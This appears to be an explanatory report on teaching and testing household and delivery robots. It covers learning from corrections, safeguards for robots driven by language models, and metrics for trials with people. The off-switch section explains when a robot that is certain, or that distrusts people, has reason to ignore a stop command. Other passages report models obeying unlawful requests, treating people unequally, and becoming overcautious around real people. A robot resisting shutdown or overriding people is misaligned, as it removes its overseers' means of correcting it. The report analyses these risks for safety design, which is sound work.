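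A robot can also misinterpret corrections if it treats each push separately. To get a robot out of a tight corner, someone may first have to push it towards a wall, and that push by itself looks like a request to drive close to walls. Li and Canberk (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, tested software that interprets a series of corrections together while the task is still going on. People conveyed what they wanted better with this software than with versions that treated each correction separately or considered only the final path.

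Sometimes a person pushes a robot for a reason that its cost function doesn't include. If an owner pushes the robot off a flower bed and the cost function covers only distance and people, the software may infer that she wants more room around a nearby neighbour. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes estimating how well the robot's existing goals can explain the correction, and learning less from it when the fit is poor. The robot still doesn't learn about flowers, but it avoids learning something false about neighbours. A poor fit is also a good reason for the robot to ask the owner what she wants.

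Someone correcting a robot aloud can name what they care about, such as flowers. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), participants looked at pictures of places and described in their own words how a robot should move there, including its speed, the length of its route and its distance from people. Two large language models turned the descriptions into rules for each setting and explained them. Participants rated the rules and explanations positively, but didn't see a robot follow the rules.

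A robot that learns from speech depends on people saying enough. "Not so close" doesn't specify how close is acceptable, whether the speaker means only herself, or whether the rule still applies tomorrow. The robot can state its interpretation, for example "I'll stay a metre away from you from now on", so that she can correct it before it acts.

### Questions the robot asks

People who demonstrate a task tend to concentrate on part of it. Someone guiding a knife-carrying robot across a kitchen may avoid the hot stove but forget to keep the blade away from people. The software may then learn that it doesn't need to keep the blade away from them. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) designed a robot that tries to find such gaps and asks about them.

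The software sorts the things it can measure into three groups: those the person taught well, those that matter but the person neglected, and those that don't matter. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards what it learned about the second, and assumes that those in the third have a weight near zero. It then shows the person pairs of movements that differ in something they neglected and tells them what to look at. For instance, it might say that it is unsure how far to stay from people.

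Twelve participants compared simulated movements of a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee past a person and a laptop. They answered ten questions for each of two tasks, with and without the new starting belief, and with and without the explanation. Each change made the learned preferences significantly more accurate, and using both helped more than their separate effects combined. People also found explained questions easier to answer. However, the researchers told the software which things had been neglected, and a robot that had to work this out for itself would sometimes ask about the wrong ones.

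Participants didn't significantly prefer the explained questions overall. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over everything else, and another liked balancing the features. Simulations partly supported these doubts. When only one feature had been neglected, explained questions helped at first, but accuracy declined as the robot kept asking, because the answers didn't show how to weigh that feature against the others. A robot should therefore ask a few narrow questions and then return to broader ones.

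Answering a robot's questions was less physically demanding than correcting the robot by hand. Merker and colleagues compared their participants with 12 others who had corrected a robot arm by moving it. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for answering questions and 31.7 for moving the arm, but overall workload didn't differ significantly.

They showed the movements in simulation because some could be dangerous for a real robot to demonstrate. If developers filter out the dangerous options instead, the software never learns how much people dislike them and may rate them too highly. Developers can use simulation for the dangerous comparisons and real movements for the harmless ones.

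A robot that asks about everything is a nuisance, so the software also has to decide whether a question is worth asking. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.64 to *w* = 3. Without asking, it should take path B. There is a 0.36 chance that this is the wrong choice, in which case B is worse than A by the equivalent of 31 cm of travel. A perfect answer would therefore save the equivalent of only 11 cm on average, which isn't worth interrupting someone for. Asking is much more worthwhile when the robot can't tell a flower bed from weeds, because a wrong guess could destroy the flowers.

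### Why an uncertain robot should allow people to stop it

The same reasoning applies to the off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple game between a person and a robot. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't certain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person allow the plan or switch the robot off.

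Suppose the robot wants to cut across a patch of plants. It is 90% sure that they are weeds, in which case the short cut is worth 10 to the owner. If they are flowers, it is worth −40. The values of the three options are

- act at once: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5
- switch itself off: 0
- let the owner decide: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Letting the owner decide is best, because she will stop the robot only if the plants are flowers. More generally, if the action is worth *U* and the person stops it whenever *U* is negative, letting her decide is worth the average of max(*U*, 0). That is always at least as good as acting without asking or switching off, and strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. A robot in this situation has no reason to disable its off switch, even when it is fairly confident that the action is good.

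The argument depends on the robot treating the person's decision as information. If the software models use of the off switch as a random event, waiting has no advantage over the better of the other two options.

It also assumes that people usually decide correctly. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, letting her decide is worth 9 − 13*e*, which is better than acting at once as long as she is wrong less than about 31% of the time. But a robot that is 99% sure the plants are weeds should act without her if she is wrong more than about 4% of the time. If the robot is completely certain, any chance that she is wrong is a reason to ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this last point, and gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

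*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) raises the same objection, that a robot can't always trust the person to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds that a robot has less incentive to defer to someone if it knows they can be irrational and is too certain of what they want.

I think the more serious objection for a household robot is that its certainty may be misplaced.

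*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that the proof requires a correctly specified model of what the person might want. If the developer left flowers out of that model, the software treats the short cut as certain to be good and has no reason within the game to wait. An incomplete goal therefore causes the damage and removes the software's incentive to let someone prevent it.

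The game also has only one person in it, who can judge the plan in time and loses nothing by being interrupted. On a pavement, the person who wants the robot to stop may be a bystander whose interests the robot isn't trying to serve. The result is a good reason to build software that stays uncertain and asks before doing something that could have serious consequences, but it doesn't justify letting that software decide whether the stop button works.

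### Stop, undo and limits on learning

A stop control should act through the safety layer, so that nothing the robot has learned can delay or overrule it. It should be on the robot itself, where a visitor can find it, because only the person holding the phone can use a control in an app. It should work without a network connection, and the robot should stay stopped until somebody restarts it. Anyone should be able to use it, even a toddler if the robot is a vacuum cleaner, since stopping it only delays the cleaning. The toddler in the car is an exception, because stopping in traffic is dangerous and the child can't judge when to do it.

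The software should be cautious about what it learns when someone presses the stop button. The person may have pressed it because the robot was too close, because the phone rang, or out of curiosity. The robot can record the event and ask about it later, but it shouldn't discourage people from pressing the button by demanding an explanation before it stops.

A separate undo control lets the owner reverse what the robot has learned. To provide it, developers have to save each change with its date and source, and describe it in words the owner can check, such as "keeps further from you in the kitchen, since you pushed it on Tuesday". The owner can then remove one bad lesson without resetting everything else. Undo can't repair physical damage, such as a ruined flower bed, so the robot should ask before doing anything irreversible, even if it is fairly sure of the answer.

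Developers also have to limit what the robot may learn, and from whom. If an impatient owner chooses path A five times, the probability the software assigns to *w* = 3 falls from 0.5 to about 0.01. The robot will then pass everyone at half a metre, including neighbours who did not teach it. The following limits would prevent that.

| What the robot could learn | Who may teach it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
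| Which of the owner's floors or lawns to avoid | Owner | None beyond the safety layer |
| How close to pass someone | That person, for themselves | Never below the safety layer's minimum gap |
| How close to pass everyone else | Anyone, but only to increase the distance | Never below the developer's default |
| Maximum speed and braking distance | Nobody | Fixed by the developer |

Bystanders need the safety layer's fixed minimum gap even if the developer sets a minimum value for *w*. With a minimum of 1.5, the robot takes the 60 cm detour however impatient its owner is. But at *w* = 1.5 it will travel at most 86 cm further to give people the extra room, so if the detour were a metre long, it would go back to passing them at 0.5 m. An owner who wants deliveries to arrive sooner can send the robot out earlier.

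## How are robots that act on spoken instructions kept within acceptable behaviour?

Owners who teach a robot with pushes or rankings can adjust only what the developer made adjustable, but owners who talk to it can ask for anything, including tasks that nobody has tested. Developers turn this open-ended speech into action with foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data such as text and images. These models contain a great deal of information about everyday life, but they also create new ways for the robot to misinterpret people.

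### From a sentence to a movement

Developers use foundation models to plan a robot's actions and to control its movement. A planning model takes in speech and camera images and breaks the request into steps. A vision-language-action model then uses the current images to turn each step directly into movement. Google DeepMind released one of each in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid that used them to fetch a watering can from a table and put it in a particular bin on a shelf.

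The planning model works by calling tools, which are functions the developer has declared in advance, such as driving to a place or passing a step to the movement model. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planning model uses video to track progress, then moves to the next step or tries again. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes other recent systems that similarly choose a skill, inspect the result and revise the plan.

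Chen, Hadfield and colleagues, at NVIDIA and the University of Michigan, demonstrated such a cycle with a robot told to put everything on the table into a bowl except a red block and a tin of tuna. The software planned four steps, one for each remaining object. It detected a collision with the bowl during the second step and a wrong object during the fourth, and switched to another tool each time. The system completed 42% of the tasks in the researchers' own benchmark, compared with 10 to 12% for the alternatives they tested.

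Misunderstandings can arise at every step. Suppose an owner says "Clear the kitchen table, I need it for dinner."

| Step | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Hearing the words | The software hears "clean" and the robot wipes around the plates |
| Working out the meaning | The planner treats everything on the table as rubbish |
| Recognising objects | The software classes a child's drawing as waste paper |
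| Choosing the steps | The planner sends a soft toy to the nearest free surface, which is the hob |
| Moving | The arm tilts a full mug |
| Judging the result | The robot reports that it has finished, with a glass still on the table |

Google's figures give some idea of where the errors come from. The planning model scored 60.0% when it directed a robot's movement model and 74.0% when it directed a person operating the robot remotely, according to *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a software company's blog post that reproduces Google's charts. Better movement would help, but many tasks failed even when a person carried out the steps. Judging progress is also hard. When Google asked the planning model which fifth of a task a video frame belonged to, the model was right 57.4% of the time. Some of its errors may have been only one fifth out, which matters less for tidying than for pouring.

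### When a gentle movement does harm

Semantic safety means avoiding actions that are harmful because of what they mean in context, even when the movement itself is gentle. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a soft toy on a hot stove. A robot arm can place the toy there slowly, without hitting anyone or anything, so its collision sensors detect no problem. The same movement would be correct with a saucepan, but the toy catches fire a few minutes later.

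Semantic safety is hard to test because a robot that fails to put a toy on a stove may have recognised the danger or may simply have dropped the toy. *HazardArena* (2026) uses pairs of scenes that have the same layout and need the same movement, but only one of which is dangerous. If a robot completes the safe task and declines the dangerous one, clumsiness probably isn't the only reason. *HazardArena* also points out that developers train movement models mainly to predict or imitate actions, so it is unclear whether what the models have learned about words and images reliably prevents dangerous actions.

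Whether an action is harmful sometimes depends on a person who isn't touching the object. Moving a walking frame out of a gangway is ordinary tidying, unless its owner is sitting nearby and can't get up without it.

### One instruction, five safeguards

Suppose the table holds a soft toy, a mug of hot tea, a laptop and a child's drawing, and somebody has just finished cooking. The planner's first plan is to put the toy on the hob, pour the tea down the sink, put the drawing in the recycling and leave the laptop until last.

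The first safeguard is a set of written behavioural rules, which the planner checks before the robot acts. If one rule is "Put nothing that can burn on a surface that may be hot," the planner has the robot put the toy on a chair. The words "may be" matter because a glass hob can look the same hot or cold. A rule such as "Never put anything on the hob" would be too strict, because it would stop the robot from returning a pan there. Sermanet and colleagues used software to generate rules from real scenes and hospital injury reports, and to amend rules that needed exceptions.

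Next, a second model checks the plan using the rules and camera images. It rejects the plan because the robot would carry the tea over the laptop on the way to the sink, so the planner has to find another route.

In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system that reviews the instruction, then each proposed action, and finally operations such as pouring or opening the gripper just before they happen. In their first tests, a general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check and a task needed ten or more checks, so each task involved over three minutes of waiting. They switched to a faster kind of model that only returns a safety score, and an ordinary program blocks the action unless the score is above a set threshold.

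A higher threshold blocks more dangerous actions but also more harmless ones. If each of ten checks wrongly blocks 2% of harmless actions, 18% of harmless tasks will be interrupted needlessly at least once.

The reviewer may also miss the same hazards as the planner. Suppose the reviewer normally misses 10% of dangerous plans. If 30% of dangerous plans involve a hazard that neither model can detect, such as the heat of the hob, the reviewer misses all of those and 10% of the rest, or 37% in total. In Zhu and colleagues' system, the planner and the reviewing model read the same written policy. This saves time on plans that the reviewer would reject, but makes both models more likely to miss a hazard that the policy omits.

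The third safeguard is a fixed list of permitted skills. An ordinary program holds the list and rejects any request from the planner for a skill that isn't on it. This robot can drive, pick things up, put them down, open drawers and speak. It has no skill for pouring, so it can't pour the tea down the sink, and the planner has it put the mug on the worktop instead.

The list should also restrict what the robot handles and where it puts things. A hob doesn't move, so the developer can mark it on the robot's map and leave it off the list of places to put things down. The robot then can't put the toy there, even if both models overlook the heat, provided it knows its own position. But it can't put a pan there either. A list is less strict than it looks if one of the permitted skills is to pass any sentence to the movement model, because the robot can then attempt almost anything.

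The robot asks for confirmation before an irreversible act. For example, it holds up a drawing and asks "Shall I throw this drawing away?", and the owner says no. "Shall I continue?" would not have told the owner what was about to happen to the drawing. People who have to confirm every step may start agreeing without listening, so the robot should ask only about acts such as throwing away, pouring out or cutting. Developers can avoid some of these questions by making the act reversible. The robot could, for instance, put papers it might wrongly discard in a tray for the owner to sort.

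Finally, a toddler runs in while the robot is carrying the mug to the worktop. The separate safety layer detects something too close and applies the brakes without using either model. This prevents a collision, but the safety layer has no information about the tea. If the robot brakes at 1.5 m/s², the tea in a mug 8 cm wide rises about 6 mm at the front edge, and sloshing after a sudden stop can roughly double that. A mug filled to within a centimetre of the rim could spill on the child. The developer should require a lid, or limit the robot's speed when it carries liquids so that it can stop more gently.

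Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, because no single layer is a perfect barrier. The layers can cover for one another as long as they fail in different situations. The list of skills and the safety layer therefore add the most protection, because they don't depend on either model understanding the scene.

### How well models judge danger on paper

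For their ASIMOV benchmark, Sermanet and colleagues used real scenes and hospital injury reports to generate 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. They measured how often a model's judgement of an action matched people's. The best score, averaged over normal and adversarial conditions, was 84.3%, achieved with generated rules. Without rules, the score under normal conditions was 83.6%. These figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the models had already learned much of what the rules contained.

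A second version, presented in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), tested several abilities separately. In one of its 319 written scenarios, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to choose the most likely injury and its severity, then predict how a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother at once, would change the risk. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the leading models of the time, averaged 92.3% on the type of injury. The top models scored only 74% on the effect of the action, which is closer to what a robot needs to predict.

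The models tested recognised risks less accurately in video than in text. On 287 generated videos, accuracy was 27 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the last moment at which a robot might prevent an injury with an average error of 0.75 seconds. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers about a metre in that time.

The researchers also used 164 images to test whether models respected a robot's physical limits. For example, a model might be told that each arm can lift 10 kg and then have to point to the objects the robot could safely pick up. Between 38.6% and 75% of the answers included something that broke the rule. After extra training on only 200 examples, one of Google's models had a lower rate than any of the others, so some of these failures seem fairly easy to fix.

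Google's newer results support that. According to Utomo's copy of the charts, its April 2026 planning model scored 47.2% on following safety instructions, and the July version scored 97.9%. The score for detecting people within a metre rose from 51.1% to 93.0%. Two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored over 90% on the instructions but 77.1% and 83.4% on detecting people. Google designed and ran these tests itself. It has also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada says tests whether a planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when it is uncertain.

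A robot that recognises physical hazards, such as hot stoves, can still treat people unfairly. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tested language models on decisions a robot might face, such as how close to come to someone, what facial expression to show, whom to rescue and how to help at home. The answers varied with people's personal characteristics. For example, models labelled mute people, but not able-bodied people, as untrustworthy. Models also accepted dangerous or unlawful instructions, including taking away someone's mobility aid. The paper cites earlier work in which a robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races. This error would be especially serious in software that slows a robot near people.

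These models are old now, and newer ones may do better. Developers can also reduce the problem by not giving the planner personal details that a task doesn't require, such as someone's nationality when the robot is deciding how much room to leave them in a corridor.

All the written tests describe the hazard in words. If a sentence mentions a hot stove, the model doesn't have to detect the stove or work out that it is hot. Written answers also can't show whether the arm will follow the safe route, the grip will hold or the robot will react in time. A model's answer could correctly explain why tea shouldn't pass over a laptop, while the movement model still carries the tea over it.

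### What happens on a physical robot

Zhu and colleagues had six current models control a robot arm in 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot. The tasks covered harmful requests, hazards along the way, sudden events, planted instructions that the user never gave, and dangers that the robot had to remember from earlier. A harmful request may be deliberate misuse or an honest mistake. In one task with a sudden event, a cat jumps into a laundry basket just as the robot is about to put a dumbbell in it. In a task that tests memory, the robot moves a pan that is being heated, and the user then asks for the pan in their hands.

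Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Without the new safeguards, harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%, including potential harm such as carrying a knife over someone's hand without touching it. The lowest and highest rates probably come from different settings, so they don't show that one model is eight times as dangerous as another. The highest would match 10 harmful results in 13 physical tasks, and the lowest would match 25 in 276 simulated runs, with three runs per task.

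The review system and shared policy reduced harm for all six models, and four of them caused no harm on the physical robot. These results are encouraging, but if each physical task was run once, 13 harmless runs are still compatible with a true harm rate of about 20%. Zhu and colleagues designed both the tests and the safeguard, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence. Their robot was an arm at a table, so the tests don't show what happens when the whole machine moves around a room.

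Simulation didn't always predict what the physical robot would do. Some models worked smoothly beside simulated people but became overly cautious around real ones, so a developer who tested only in simulation could end up with a robot that won't hand its owner a cup.

### Better models or hard limits?

Better models may well solve much of this problem. Nobody can list every harmful combination of object, place and person, and a program that checks force and distance can't tell a toy from a saucepan. Only a system with broad knowledge of the world can handle cases the developer didn't think of. The models also appear to be improving quickly, with a jump from 47.2% to 97.9% in about four months.

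But 97.9% is low for a safety function. If a household robot had to follow five safety instructions a day and did as well as in the test, it would break one about every ten days. Many of those failures would be harmless, but a safety layer may have to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. The developer would also have to retest the model after every update.

In the model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind prohibits safety-critical uses of its planning model, including healthcare, transport and other settings where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. A robot carrying hot tea past a toddler seems close to that description.

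People who trust only hard limits are therefore right about any hazard that could seriously injure someone and that a simple program can check. Developers can often replace a question of meaning with a simple check by restricting the robot's job. Software may struggle to judge whether a particular child should have a certain cup, but a robot without access to the kettle can't hand anyone boiling water. Similarly, knives can go in a drawer that the robot can't open.

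Hard limits are much less useful for protecting the drawing or the walking frame. Banning the robot from touching paper or mobility aids would protect them, but some people will want a robot precisely because it can bring them their walking frame. So the developer has to rely on models and confirmation, and accept that the robot will sometimes make mistakes. That seems reasonable for a drawing that the owner can take back out of a tray. Mistakes with the walking frame are harder to accept, so the robot should be able to bring the frame to its owner but need the owner's permission to take it away.

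## How can a robot's behaviour be tested before the public meets it?

Developers can't be sure from a robot's design how it will behave around people, but they can test it in stages, from simulation to supervised trials in public. Each stage exposes more people to the robot, so the team should decide beforehand what result would justify moving on. The criteria below are illustrative. An encounter means that a person and the robot come close enough that one of them has to adjust.

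| Stage | What it can reveal | Typical blind spot | Criterion for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Planner errors, freezing in crowds, dangerous speeds | Simulated people follow a formula, and simulated sensors may work too well | No avoidable collision in 3,000 runs, including runs with people who never yield |
| Laboratory scenarios with briefed people | How the real machine brakes, turns and passes, and how that feels | Participants know what is coming, and are often young and healthy | No contact in 60 runs of each scenario |
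| Closed site, such as one office building | Glare, worn floors, lifts, low batteries, daily routines | Staff learn to keep out of the way | No contact in 3,000 encounters, at least 300 of them with first-time visitors |
| Supervised public trial | Children, crowds, pranks, people looking at their phones | The supervisor prevents failures, and rare events don't occur | No contact, and no intervention that prevented one, in 10,000 encounters |

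### From simulation to the street

A team can run thousands of simulated encounters overnight, including ones that would be dangerous with real people. Francis and colleagues recommend using simulation to weed out bad planners before they reach a robot. Researchers at their symposium noted that simulation is good for discovering problems but can't replace real tests.

Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) had the same experience in *RESONATE*, a set of laboratory tests in Turin. They wanted to include planners that had learned by trial and error in simulation, but most of those they considered worked poorly in the real world. One popular planner made only one decision every two seconds on the robot's computer, while the others made 20 a second. At its top speed of 0.6 m/s, the robot would have travelled 1.2 m between that planner's decisions.

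In the laboratory, people act out particular encounters with a robot. Francis and colleagues suggest describing each encounter on a "scenario card". In the card for a head-on meeting, a robot and a person move in opposite directions through a space wide enough for both to pass. The test is a failure if there is a collision or the robot doesn't get out in time. People are free to do unexpected things, such as stopping to answer the phone. Researchers have also created less orderly conditions by inviting people to social events with robots moving among them.

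Testing at a closed site adds weeks of ordinary use, but the people there get used to the robot. Some researchers at the symposium reported that robots with a good record around their developers had then collided with visitors, probably because the developers had learned to keep their distance without realising it. They also reported that people new to robots were the least forgiving of errors, and the staff who looked after the robots were the most forgiving. A team should therefore analyse results from first-time visitors separately, and shouldn't let its own staff decide whether the robot is polite enough.

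In a public trial, a supervisor has to be ready to stop the robot, but their interventions can make the results look too good. If the supervisor steps in five times in 2,000 encounters, the team should report five possible failures, then replay the recordings in simulation to estimate what the robot would have done. Francis and colleagues add that a team should respect people's privacy and consent, and should expose people to a test only if the team knows what it wants to learn.

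### What to measure

Every team counts collisions, but collisions are too rare to reveal much in a short trial, and people prevent many of them by getting out of the way. Researchers have used close to a hundred other measures, and Francis and colleagues recommend 19 of them.

A robot's closest distance to a person is easy to record but can mislead. In a scenario with a narrow turn, Trepella and colleagues found that one planner kept an average of 0.83 m from the nearest person, more than any of the other seven. But it reached its goal in only one of five runs, because it kept stopping at the corner just as someone appeared. A team using this measure also has to state which distance it counts as too close in the setting being tested.

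The time a person loses to a robot is how long a walk takes with the robot there minus how long the same walk takes without it. Someone who normally walks 12 m in 8.6 seconds but takes 10.6 seconds when the robot is there has lost 2 seconds. Only one of the 19 recommended measures counts other people's time. A team that records only the robot's time will prefer planners that make people wait.

An average can hide large delays for a few people. Suppose 297 people lose half a second each and three wheelchair users lose 40 seconds each. The average loss is only 0.9 seconds. Francis and colleagues advise publishing the whole distribution, for instance as a histogram.

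To count abrupt stops, the team sets a deceleration limit, such as 1 m/s², and records each time the robot exceeds it. Many abrupt stops may mean late detection or false alarms, so somebody has to watch the video to tell which. A low count can also be misleading, because a robot that doesn't react to people at all will have no abrupt stops.

Questionnaires are the most direct way to find out how people felt. Francis and colleagues recommend keeping them short and offering answers that fit the question. For example, the answers to "How safe was the robot's motion?" could range from "unsafe" to "safe", plus "not applicable". The team should also check whether people answer the same way when asked again. Questionnaires take up people's time, so it makes sense to wait until the robot is reliable enough to be worth asking about.

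### Who gave way?

Most of these measures don't show who prevented a collision. In *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, Wenzel and Probst (2025) simulated a robot and a person walking towards each other from 20 m apart. Each either avoided the other or went straight on. The clearance was 1.18 m when only the person gave way and 1.54 m when both did. The scores for intrusion on personal space were 0.11 and 0.10 respectively. Neither result would have identified the robot as a problem. The robot scored better for smoothness when it went straight on, because it never turned or braked.

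They therefore proposed measuring responsibility. Let *d* be the distance between the centres of the robot and the person at their closest point if both keep their present speed and direction, and let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be their radii. The conflict between them is

*K* = max(0, 1 − *d* / (*r*₁ + *r*₂))

This is 1 if they are heading straight for each other and 0 if they will just miss. Each one's responsibility is the share of the initial conflict that their own changes of speed or direction removed. Suppose both radii are 0.5 m and *d* is 0.2 m, so *K* is 0.8. A woman steps aside, which raises *d* to 0.8 m and cuts *K* to 0.2. The robot then turns slightly and removes the remaining 0.2. She removed 0.6 of the original 0.8, so her responsibility is 75% and the robot's is 25%.

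Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), in *Responsibility and Engagement*, extended this method. They gave a conflict no weight until 12 seconds before the closest approach, then more weight as that moment neared. They also added engagement, the share of a conflict that someone creates, for instance by turning towards another person. In one simulation, a robot met two people walking together. When it went round both of them to its left, it created no conflict with either. When it went round both to its right, it created 20% of its conflict with the second person. When it went between them, it swerved away from the first person and towards the second. It then created 56% of its conflict with the second person, who had to do three-quarters of the avoiding.

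In the next test, three kinds of robot each went through a 10 m square with 20 simulated pedestrians 50 times. When the robot ignored everyone, the pedestrians typically did about 99% of the avoiding. A robot that reacted only to things within 1 m typically did 3% of the avoiding, and one that planned further ahead did 33%.

The scores still need interpretation. When a robot overtakes a person from behind, the person may do none of the avoiding, and shouldn't be expected to. The method also gives too little credit for acting early. Suppose a robot moves aside 4.4 seconds before the closest approach and removes half the conflict, and the person removes the other half 0.7 seconds before. By my calculation, the robot gets 40% of the responsibility and the person 60%. The robot in the Japanese corridor study also moved aside about 4.4 seconds ahead, and people liked it for that. Probst and colleagues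 tested the method only on simulated people, and plan to compare the scores with recordings of real ones.

Simulations often misrepresent how people react to a robot. Simulated pedestrians who always yield can make a robot that ignores people look nearly harmless. Some simulators instead use pedestrians who follow recorded paths and never react, so a cautious planner may freeze where real people would have made room. A team should test with both kinds, and add people who stop suddenly or change direction. It can then use the laboratory and the closed site to measure how often real people yield.

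### Do the measurements match people's opinions?

In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) compared 11 measures with people's ratings. They recorded a real robot in eight scenarios with three settings each, 24 runs in all. They turned the recordings into animations seen from above, and 70 people from Italy, Spain and France rated the robot's unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and foresight.

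People's ratings tended to follow the robot's distance from the nearest person, the time it spent within 0.45 m of someone, and how long it took to reach its goal. None of the measures matched ratings of smoothness well. Even how much the robot turned in total had no clear relationship with them. A measure based on the force model of pedestrians didn't clearly match any single rating.

The researchers also checked whether the measures sorted the runs into the same two groups as the ratings did, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. All 11 measures together scored −0.04, and the best combination scored 0.54. But they tried 2,047 combinations on only 24 runs, so some were bound to fit fairly well by luck, and the best one may do worse on new data. The animations also couldn't convey what it is like to have a robot coming towards you.

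Another approach is to train software to predict people's ratings. For *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues, 2025), people watched overhead videos of robots, each with a description of the robot's task, and scored them from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". The researchers collected 4,427 robot journeys, 96% of them simulated, and made further versions by removing walls. After checking the quality of the answers, they had 4,402 rated journeys from 22 people, and used most of these journeys to train a neural network.

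On 211 journeys kept back for testing, the network's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores. The best of the usual measures, the largest number of people within 0.4 m of the robot, had a correlation of only 0.42 (ignoring the sign). That comparison favours the network, because its inputs included many of the usual measures. Comparing it with a simple weighted sum of those measures would have been fairer.

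The network can also take the task into account. It gave almost no points to a robot that moved very slowly while looking for a fire extinguisher, and it lowered the score of a robot carrying samples of a deadly virus when it moved fast or passed close to someone. However, the training data covered only rooms 6 to 10 m across and robots with no task beyond reaching a destination.

The selection of raters worries me more. The researchers started with 49 people, dropped 15 who hadn't answered all the control questions, then dropped 12 more whose answers were inconsistent or too far from the group's average. This removes careless raters, but it could also remove someone who consistently needs more room than most people do. The dataset lists raters' age, gender and country but not whether they have a disability, so nobody can check whether this happened. A score like this is useful for comparing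 versions quickly during development, but a team should still ask the people who will meet the robot before deciding it is ready.

### Eight planners in one laboratory

RESONATE combined measurements with ratings from people who had shared a room with the robot. Trepella and colleagues tested eight planners in eight scenarios, including head-on passing, overtaking, crossing paths and a narrow turn. In the last scenario, a person deliberately got in the robot's way. The team ran each planner five times in each scenario, for a total of 320 runs.

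Two of the planners came from crowd simulation. The other six were versions of two common methods, DWA and MPPI. DWA compares the speeds and turns available to the robot at that moment, while MPPI compares many possible paths further ahead. Each method had one version with no social rules, one with a comfort zone around people, and one with a penalty based on the force model.

The robot succeeded in 278 runs. It hit a person in 7 and something else in 8, ran out of time in 24, and had a software failure in 3. Counting only collisions would have missed 27 of the 42 failures.

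DWA with a comfort zone reached its goal in all 40 of its runs, but in head-on passing people rated it only 2.25 out of 5 on average, against 3.85 for MPPI with the force penalty. DWA with the force penalty failed in four of the five narrow turns but had the highest ratings in a scenario that mixed several kinds of encounter. The best planner therefore seemed to depend on the situation. With five runs each, most of these differences could be due to chance. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, the only statistically significant difference in the ratings was in how natural the movement looked in the narrow turn.

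The 30 participants were volunteers aged 20 to 40, about three-quarters of them men, and most had some familiarity with robots. They walked at no more than 1 m/s, which is slow for a healthy adult. Each wore a frame around the neck so that ten cameras in the room could track them to within millimetres, and the robot's software received those positions. The experiments therefore compared planners fairly, but they didn't test whether the robot could track people with its own sensors.

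### How many runs are enough?

If a robot fails with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence. For a small *p*, the answer is about

*p* = 3 / *n*

So the 300 clean encounters in the earlier wheelchair example show that the failure rate is probably below about 1%, while 30 clean runs would show only that it is probably below about 10%. If one of *n* runs fails, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and if two fail, it rises to about 6.3/*n*.

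By this reasoning, the planner that succeeded in all 40 runs in Turin could still fail about 7% of the time in similar tests. Its five clean runs in any single scenario are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. (The shortcut is inaccurate for so few runs, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

Runs with the same people aren't fully independent. Suppose ten employees do 30 runs each, and the results of any one person's runs have a correlation of 0.1. The 300 runs then contain about as much information as

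300 / (1 + 29 × 0.1) ≈ 77

independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 4%. Recruiting more people is usually better than asking the same people to do more runs.

Comparing two versions often takes more runs than developers expect. If the new version succeeds in 45 of 50 runs and the old one in 40 of 50, the difference is 10 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points worse to 24 points better. Two equally good versions, each with an 85% success rate, would show a gap at least this large in either direction about one time in five by chance. If the true success rates were 90% and 80%, the team would need about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

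A team can save runs by testing both versions of a robot in the same scenes. Probst and colleagues did this in their crowd simulation, starting each type of robot with the same random settings. If the new version succeeds in every scene where the old one did and in five others, only those five scenes distinguish the versions. If the versions were equally good, the chance that all five would favour the same one is 1 in 16. That is stronger evidence than the separate runs gave, but not conclusive.

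### From one robot to a fleet

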